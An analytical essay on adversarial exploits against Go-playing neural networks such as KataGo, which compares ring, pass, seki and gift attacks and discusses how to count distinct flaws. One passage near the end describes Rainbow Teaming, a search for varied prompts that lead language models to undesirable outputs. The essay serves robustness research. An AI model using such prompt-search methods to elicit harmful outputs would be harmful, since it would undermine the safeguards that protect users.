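The error measures another output, which predicts the owner of each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. If White owns the point and the network predicts 1, the squared error is 4. Always predicting 0, which favors neither player, would give an error of 1. The convolutional network's error of 2.58 is much worse, so it often predicted the wrong owner with high confidence. ResTNet's 1.07 is a large improvement, but no better on average than always predicting 0.

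Ju and colleagues give each loss rate a margin of error of about three percentage points, which assumes that all 720 games are independent. But the games come from only 24 openings, and a network may repeat a mistake in all 30 games from one opening. If the result depended entirely on the opening, the margins would be about 18 points for the convolutional network and 17 for ResTNet. The 46.5-point difference between the two networks' loss rates would still be too large to attribute to chance.

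This test of ResTNet is narrower than the attack on Tseng and colleagues' transformer. The adversary didn't have to induce ResTNet to build a ring, and it was the original version, trained only against KataGo. It still succeeded in 23.91% of the games. A retrained adversary may do much better, since fine-tuning raised the original's win rate against the pure transformer from 2.5% at 512 visits to 78% at 65,536 visits.

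ResTNet's results on ladders suggest why the hybrid helps. A ladder can run across the whole board, and a stone at the far end may decide whether the defender escapes. Ju and colleagues trained a small additional output to predict this outcome, and its accuracy was 59.2% with the convolutional network and 80.0% with the hybrid. Direct connections across the board seem to make information about distant stones easier to use, which would help with rings too, but judging a ring also requires the network to combine that information correctly.

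### Architecture or training

*Vision transformer* states that the experiment rules out convolutional networks as the root cause. The experiment shows that the error can occur without convolutions, but they may still make it worse. ResTNet lost far fewer games than a convolutional network trained on the same data, so the network's design seems to affect how severe the problem is.

A weaker form of Wu's explanation also remains possible. A transformer can connect distant patches directly, but it may not learn to use those connections to identify a ring. It might still learn to pass a liberty count from each part of a group to the next, because this works in nearly all the positions it encounters. Nobody has examined whether the transformer does this. The experiment excludes only the version in which the network's design forces it to relay liberties.

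Tseng and colleagues think the likely remaining causes are AlphaZero-style training and deep learning in general. Self-play is a plausible cause for the same reasons as in KataGo. The transformer's loss in the Flying Dagger fits this account because self-play had left the same gap in two different designs.

But the ResTNet experiment suggests that training without self-play can also produce the weakness. Its convolutional network was trained on human games and still confidently misjudged the rings. People know how to handle a ring but seldom play one, so a million human games may contain very few useful examples. A shortage of examples could therefore explain the weakness in networks trained on either human games or self-play. This evidence is limited, because the network was much weaker than current KataGo and may have misjudged large groups in general. Breaking each ring by one stone, as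 in the 11 by 11 pair, would help to distinguish a problem with rings from a problem with large groups.

The hardest explanation to test is that the weakness comes from deep learning in general, since this covers every design and training method. The existing results show that several networks failed to learn a correct rule for rings from their particular training, not that a neural network cannot learn one. Testing a convolutional network trained by a method that rewards varied opponents, or a much deeper transformer, would be informative.

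AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the game-analysis service now runs KataGo's strongest transformer on its servers, and claims that it misreads complicated fights less often. The company sells this analysis, and its claim is about general strength rather than a test on cyclic groups. KataGo's official training also includes practice with cyclic groups, so a good result from one of its transformers could come from the design or from that practice. The fairest test would train a transformer and a convolutional network on the same data, then train a new adversary against each.

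## How many flaws were found

Wang et al. and Tseng et al. describe nineteen trained adversaries with a working exploit. Sixteen capture rings, and the other three use the pass, seki and gift exploits. Counting the flaws requires a rule for deciding when two attacks are the same. The table below applies six such rules to the sixteen ring attacks. The "iterated line" consists of the original adversary and its nine successors from iterated training, a1 to a9. The "official line" consists of the adversaries that attacked KataGo's own repaired networks.

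| Rule | Two attacks are the same if | Number of ring attacks | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained adversary | The same network plays both | 16 | Recording what each search found |
| Board shape | Their rings usually look alike | About 13 | Choosing practice positions |
| Repair | Training against one stops the other | 10 in the iterated line, 3 in the official line | Estimating the work of defence |
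| Transfer | They beat each other's victims | 10 or 1 in the iterated line | Finding other programs at risk |
| Human lesson | The same advice defeats both | 1 or 2 | Teaching players to defend |
| Internal cause | The same faulty calculation lets both succeed | Unknown | Designing a lasting repair |

The pass, seki and gift attacks add three to most of these numbers, so the total for all known attacks ranges from about four to nineteen, even though there is no disagreement about what happened in the games.

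### Adversaries and board shapes

Counting adversaries takes no judgement, but the result mostly reflects how many training runs the researchers did. If they had stopped the iterated training after five rounds, there would be twelve ring adversaries instead of sixteen, and KataGo would have had the same weaknesses. This count also leaves out attacks people found by hand, such as the ring positions Go players contributed to KataGo's training. It includes the original adversary only once, although that adversary used at least two different attacks during its training.

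Tseng and colleagues made heat maps that let readers compare the attacks by shape. The maps cover fifteen of the sixteen ring adversaries, each against its own victim. One map shows how often each point belonged to the captured ring, and others show the stones inside the ring and elsewhere on the board.

In the iterated line, a2 built a larger ring than a1. The ring then shrank and moved towards the centre of the board along one axis in round 3 and along the other in round 4. It grew again in round 5 and hardly changed in round 6. In round 7, a checkerboard pattern of stones appeared near the edges and remained in round 8. The ninth adversary's ring was slightly smaller.

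The other maps differ more. Big-adversary's ring is long and large. Atari-adversary's map highlights the bamboo joints in the ring and the isolated stones beside it. ViT-adversary's ring lies in the centre, with a second boundary of stones around it. Stall-adversary usually builds a ring that fits a 6 by 6 square, and its maps look much like the original adversary's.

The fifteen adversaries reduce to twelve shapes if a6 is grouped with a5, a8 with a7, and stall-adversary with the original. May23-adversary has no heat map, but its ring sits in the middle of one side, which makes thirteen. The true number could be lower, because the researchers mainly compared each iterated adversary with the one before it, and a late ring may resemble a much earlier one. A finer rule would give a higher number, for example by separating a7, which usually builds two or three kos inside the ring, from a8, which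 usually builds only one.

The maps are also averages, so they can hide differences between one adversary's games. If an adversary builds one ring in half of its games and a completely separate ring in the other half, every point of both rings appears at 50%. A single ring that shifts from game to game can produce a similarly pale map. The researchers also rotated each board to bring the ring's centre into the top left quarter. This may blur rings near the middle of the board, because shifting a ring's centre one point across the middle line changes the rotation.

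The maps for a1 to a9 come from games in which the victim used only 16 visits, because many of these adversaries fail against deeper search. The low visit count probably matters little, since the original adversary's maps for 16 and 4,096 visits are almost identical.

The shape of the ring affects the board sizes on which an attack works. Against victims with 512 visits, a9 wins with its small ring on boards as small as 11 by 11, while atari-adversary needs at least 15 by 15, presumably because its long, jointed ring takes up more room. Shape also helps in choosing training positions, since a network that has practised on one kind of ring may still lose to another. But shape doesn't reliably predict which attacks a repaired network can resist. With 512 visits, v9, the final iterated victim, usually loses to stall-adversary's ring, although it had learned to resist the original adversary's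 similar one.

### Repairs and the order of repairs

A developer may care more about how many repairs the program needs than about shape. Under the repair rule, an attack is new if it beats a network that has already learned to resist the earlier ones. Each adversary in the iterated line does this, so there are ten attacks, including the original. But a5, a6 and a8 did poorly against their own victims when those victims searched with 16 or more visits, so only seven would count at that level of search.

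In the official line, may23-adversary beat a network that had learned to resist the original adversary, and big-adversary beat one that had learned to resist continuous-adversary. No reported repair stopped only one of may23-adversary and continuous-adversary, so under the rule those two count as one attack and the four adversaries count as three.

Both numbers may be too high because they depend on the order of repairs. Suppose that training against attack A stops only A, training against B stops A and B, and training against C stops all three. A developer who finds the attacks in alphabetical order will make three repairs and count three flaws, while one who finds C first will count only one. The researchers made their repairs only in the order in which they found the attacks, and each victim's training data still included games against all the earlier adversaries. Nobody has reported training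 the 2022 network against a9 alone and testing it against the other nine.

It is also not always clear whether a repair has succeeded, because the result can depend on how many search visits the program uses. Throughout the last round of defence, v9 won about 97% of its games against a8 when it used 300 visits. With 8 visits, its win rate rose from 49% to 74% during the round, so it still lost about a quarter of its games.

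Some protection did carry over between the two lines. Continuous-adversary trained against KataGo's official networks and took no part in the iterated training, but the iterated victims became steadily better at resisting it up to v4, then stopped improving. Training against other ring attacks therefore gave them partial protection against this one, which a count that treats flaws only as "same" or "different" would miss.

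A repair also helps show whether attacks share a flaw only if it targets just one of them. KataGo resisted both continuous-adversary and the gift adversary after the February 2024 update, but David Wu had added positions from both, so their failure against the updated network is no reason to think they exploited the same error.

### Transfer is not symmetric

Another approach is to play each adversary against the other's victim. If two adversaries exploit the same flaw, we might expect both to win. The table gives the adversaries' win rates.

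| Adversary | Against the December 2023 network | Against v9 |
|---|---|---|
| continuous-adversary | 65% | 5% |
| a9 | 36% | 59% |

Three of these figures are for victims with 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues give no visit count for the 5%.

If an adversary must win 30% of its games for an attack to count as transferring, a9's attack transfers to the December 2023 network but continuous-adversary's does not transfer to v9. With a threshold of 5%, both transfer, and with one of 40%, neither does. On the Elo scale, a win rate of 36% corresponds to a deficit of

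$$400\log_{10}\frac{0.64}{0.36}\approx 100\text{ points},$$

and one of 5% to a deficit of about 512. Moving to the other victim costs a9 about 163 points relative to its result at home, and it costs continuous-adversary about 619.

If a9 exploits the same flaw as continuous-adversary, then continuous-adversary must exploit the same flaw as a9. Transfer can work in only one direction, so it cannot define "the same flaw" without a further rule. Continuous-adversary's low win rate against v9 is also hard to dismiss, because such a weak player needs an exploit to win even 5% of its games. The wins suggest that v9 still misjudges some of continuous-adversary's rings.

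The iterated line has the same asymmetry on a larger scale. Tseng and colleagues played all of its adversaries against all of its victims. An adversary could usually beat its own victim and every earlier one, but not the later victims once they had at least 16 visits. In an idealised version of these results, adversary *i* beats victim *j* exactly when

$$i\ge j.$$

For any two adversaries in this line, only the later one's attack transfers. For example, a7 beats v3, but a3 loses to v7. The ten attacks are therefore all different if two attacks must transfer in both directions to count as the same, and all the same if one direction is enough.

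If transfer in one direction were enough, however, the rule would treat the ring, pass and gift attacks as one, although they involve different mistakes. The original ring adversary beats the undefended 2022 network, which is also the pass adversary's victim. Several ring adversaries beat the December 2023 network, which is the gift adversary's victim. A successful transfer is good evidence that the victim has some weakness that the attack exploits, but another attack on that victim may exploit a different one.

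Whether an attack transfers to another network also depends on how the adversary plays. Both a9 and atari-adversary trained against v9. When they played the December 2023 network with 256 visits, a9 won 66% of its games and atari-adversary won 4%. The two adversaries may exploit different errors, or a9's strategy may work against more unexpected replies.

The matches do help show when the flaws arose. By the end of each round, an adversary's training data no longer included its games from the previous round, but it could still beat the earlier victims without practising against them. The flaw it exploited was therefore probably in those victims all along, not created by the later repairs.

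The differences between the victims also matter less with very little search. At 4 visits, every victim in these tests was still vulnerable, though the December 2023 network did better than the rest. Repaired networks may therefore still misjudge many rings and rely on search to correct the error.

### Human lessons and internal causes

People need far fewer lessons to overcome a weakness like this than the programs need repairs. Tseng and colleagues base one of their definitions of robustness on comparing programs with people. They imagine an all-knowing observer who watches the program play and may ask a person of ordinary skill to take over some of its decisions. The program is "human-robust" if there are no moments at which this person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally achieve a substantially better result.

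None of the tested Go programs meets this standard. The researchers say an amateur could defend against their attacks virtually every time. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as a beginner's unnecessary captures that happen to save a ring.

The attacks can be grouped by what the person would do at the critical moment. Against most ring attacks, the person captures the inside group in time. Against atari-adversary, the person captures one of the many stones in atari and avoids filling the ring's own last liberties. These responses could count as two lessons, or as one lesson about watching a surrounded group's liberties. The gift, pass and seki exploits each need different advice: not to offer the two stones, not to pass before the position is settled, and to pass when any other move would lose a group.

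An expert judged that one lesson covers all the iterated attacks. This judgement is convincing, but nobody tested it on learners. One simple experiment would be to teach beginners to answer one version and then show them positions from the others. The lesson would have to be specific, because advice as general as "read the position carefully" would cover all nineteen attacks without showing how many separate flaws they exploit.

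Counting flaws by what a human has to learn gives a low number only for defenders. Kellin Pelrine had already mastered the original attack but still found continuous-adversary's version hard to carry out.

Counting by internal cause comes closest to counting the weaknesses themselves, but it has the least evidence because nobody has published activation comparisons for the later ring attacks or the gift attack. Similar rings could exploit different faulty calculations, and atari-adversary might exploit the same faulty calculation as the original attack even though its victim's final blunder is different.

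### Does one weakness explain the ring attacks?

One piece of evidence for a single weakness is that the ring appears in sixteen attacks on networks with different training histories and two different designs. The one-stone comparisons are more direct evidence, because opening the ring sharply changed the estimates of both KataGo and the transformer, which a general difficulty with large groups would not explain.

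Atari-adversary adds some independent support, since it reached a ring attack from a mostly non-cyclic checkpoint. But its discovery was less independent than it would have been from random weights, because that checkpoint already built rings occasionally and the original adversary had turned to rings when trained further from it.

The number of ring attacks is much weaker evidence, because most of the searches began with an adversary that already captured rings.

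| Starting point | Ended with a ring attack | Ended with another exploit |
|---|---|---|
| A ring-building adversary | 14 | 0 |
| Any other network | 2 | 3 |

All fourteen searches in the first row started with a ring attack and kept it. The five in the second row were the original, pass, seki, gift and atari adversaries, and only two of them ended with rings. Rings account for 84% of all nineteen adversaries but only 40% of those that did not start with a ring attack. With five cases, the 95% confidence interval for that 40% runs from about 5% to 85%, so rings could be either the dominant weakness or one of many.

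The difference also affects how many flaws may remain undiscovered. Biologists who sample species use the Good–Turing estimate, in which the chance that the next find is a new kind is roughly

$$\frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{total finds}}.$$

If ring attacks count as one kind, three of the nineteen adversaries (about 16%) used other kinds: pass, seki and gift. Among the five searches that did not start from a ring attack, the share was three of five (60%). Neither percentage is a serious forecast for future searches, because the searches used different victims and the seki exploit existed only after the defence against early passing was added. But the difference between them shows how starting from known attacks can make a list of flaws look nearly complete.

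The bias is even stronger for attacks that still work when the victim searches deeply. Every ring adversary known to win often against its own victim at 4,096 visits or more is either the original or one of its descendants. These adversaries are good evidence that the repairs left something to exploit, but because they share an origin, they don't independently show that rings are the best thing to exploit.

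The failure of repairs to carry over is evidence against a single weakness, but not strong evidence. A network might correct its evaluation of one shape but keep the general error. It might also learn to recognise how a particular adversary's games develop without evaluating the ring any better, as the success of stall-adversary suggests. In either case, one weakness would look like several under the repair rule.

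"One weakness" can also mean two things. The network may contain one calculation that goes wrong whenever a large group forms a ring, such as counting the same liberties twice, as Wu suggested. Or it may have no general method for rings and make unrelated mistakes on different ones. A human would describe both as not understanding rings. But correcting the one calculation could stop every ring attack at once, whereas a network without a general method might need a separate repair for each mistake.

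One useful test would be to take positions from all sixteen ring attacks and make a copy of each with the ring opened by one stone. If the 2022 network misjudged nearly all of the closed versions and few of the open ones, the attacks would at least share a trigger. If later training then corrected only the shapes each network had trained on, it would be reasonable to infer one weakness that training had only partly repaired. Finding out whether a single calculation causes the errors would still require experiments inside the network.

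For now, it makes sense to count the original ring attack and its close variants as one weakness. They require the same defence, the ring itself causes the error in the positions researchers have checked, and practice against some variants gives partial protection against another. Atari-adversary probably belongs with them but may also exploit a tendency to connect stones when a group is short of liberties. The ring weakness, the pass error, the gift error and the flaw in the pass-alive defence make at least four flaws. The last is in a rule the researchers added, so only three of the four are in KataGo's networks.

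### An exploit without enough evidence to classify

One earlier result on Go cannot be placed in this count. In *Approximate exploitability* (2022), Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker to beat a proprietary copy of AlphaZero, using a method similar to victim-play with A-MCTS. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker won 90% of its games against AlphaZero without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits.

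Timbers and colleagues did not publish full game records, so outsiders can't check whether AlphaZero lost a cyclic group. They also can't run the program to test a repair, swap adversaries with other programs or compare its activations. The attack on AlphaZero counts as one more under the adversary rule, but under the other rules it could be new or the same as a known one.

Even the victim's strength is uncertain. Wang and colleagues estimated it by comparing AlphaZero with older programs whose approximate human ranks were known.

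| Basis for the estimate | Estimated rating of AlphaZero with 800 visits |
|---|---|
| The program Pachi with 10,000 playouts | 3813 |
| Pachi with 100,000 playouts | 3419 |
| The program GnuGo | 3174 |

The top-ranked human at the time was rated 3845. A player with the highest of these estimates should win about 97.5% of games against one with the lowest. A fourth comparison, through the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, put AlphaZero slightly above Sedol. The victim may therefore have been superhuman or only at the level of a strong professional.

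The pass attack is an unlikely explanation for the win rate at 800 visits, since it won no games once KataGo had 32 visits. A ring attack is plausible because AlphaZero used the same general training method as KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which all lose to ring attacks. But AlphaZero could also have made an error that nobody has found in those programs. A few complete games would probably show whether a ring was involved. Wang and colleagues published many of their games and sent others to Wu, so people outside the team could recognise the cyclic attack, reproduce it and find new versions.

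### How software testers would count the attacks

Software testers have a similar problem. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program many altered inputs and saves those that make it crash, but many of the saved inputs may trigger the same bug. To avoid reading them all, testers group the crashes automatically, for instance by the path the program took through its code. This can spread one bug across many groups or put different bugs in the same group.

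*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) instead counted bugs by fixes to the program. If one fix stopped several crashes, those crashes counted as one bug. By this count, a large number of apparently different crashes came from a few bugs.

A lost game of Go corresponds to a software crash, and the shape of the ring is a convenient label for grouping games, much as the code path is for grouping crashes. Counting bugs by their fixes works well for the pass attack. The pass-alive defence stopped that attack completely, so all of the pass adversary's wins count as one bug. The defence introduced a second bug, the seki exploit.

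The ring attacks are harder to count this way. Applying the retraining runs in order would give ten bugs in the iterated line, but a retraining run is harder to check than a software fix, which programmers can normally inspect to confirm that it corrects a single mistake. Retraining changes weights throughout a network, and nobody can easily tell whether it corrected the judgement of rings or taught the network to avoid one opponent's positions. A crude rule could also make separate bugs look like one. If a programmer forced KataGo to capture every surrounded group as soon as possible, this might stop several ring attacks at once, though it would waste many moves in normal games. The attacks would then count as one bug even if they had different causes.

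### Counting filled cells on a grid

Quality-diversity search uses another kind of count. Researchers divide the possible results into a grid, using features they choose in advance, and the search tries to find a strong example for each cell. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) uses one such method, MADRID, to find weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays simulated football.

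MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and sorts situations by which cell the ball is in. It keeps separate examples for different reference policies, which are other ways of playing the same situation. At each step it alters a saved situation and measures TiZero's regret, or how much worse TiZero does than the reference policy. If the regret is higher than that of the example already in the cell, the new situation replaces that example. This produces a map of where on the pitch TiZero plays badly.

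The heat maps contain enough information to draw a rough version of this grid for the iterated line. Suppose the features are the ring's position (corner, side or centre) and whether the inside group usually contains kos.

| Position of the ring | Without kos | With kos |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | Original, a1, a2 | – |
| Side | a3 | – |
| Centre | a4, a5, a6, a9 | a7, a8 |

The ten adversaries fall into four of the six cells. Adding ring size as a third feature, with two values, separates a2 from the original and a1, and a4 from the adversaries that make larger rings in the centre. The same ten then fall into six of twelve cells, so the count rises by half although nobody has trained another adversary or learned anything new about KataGo.

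The number of filled cells therefore measures how varied the examples are on the chosen features, not the number of flaws. It is still useful for defence, because a developer could see that the iterated line contains no ring with kos in a corner and train an adversary to look for one. This would counter some of the bias in the Go experiments, where each new adversary could keep the strategy it inherited. It would also give a network more varied rings to train on.

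Samvelyan's method, Rainbow Teaming, applies a similar search to language models. It collects varied prompts that lead a model to produce undesirable outputs and sorts them by features, which differ between tests of safety, question answering and cybersecurity. As with the rings, the number of filled categories depends on the features, and prompts in different categories may succeed for the same underlying reason.

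A grid also limits the search to differences its designers thought of. The gift attack does not fit on a grid of ring positions and inside groups because it does not involve a ring. A grid of more general features, such as how many stones change status at the decisive moment and how many moves ahead the danger lies, could include both kinds of attack. It would separate the gift attack from the ring attacks because the gift attack's danger lies a small, fixed number of moves ahead, but it would probably put many different rings in the same cell.
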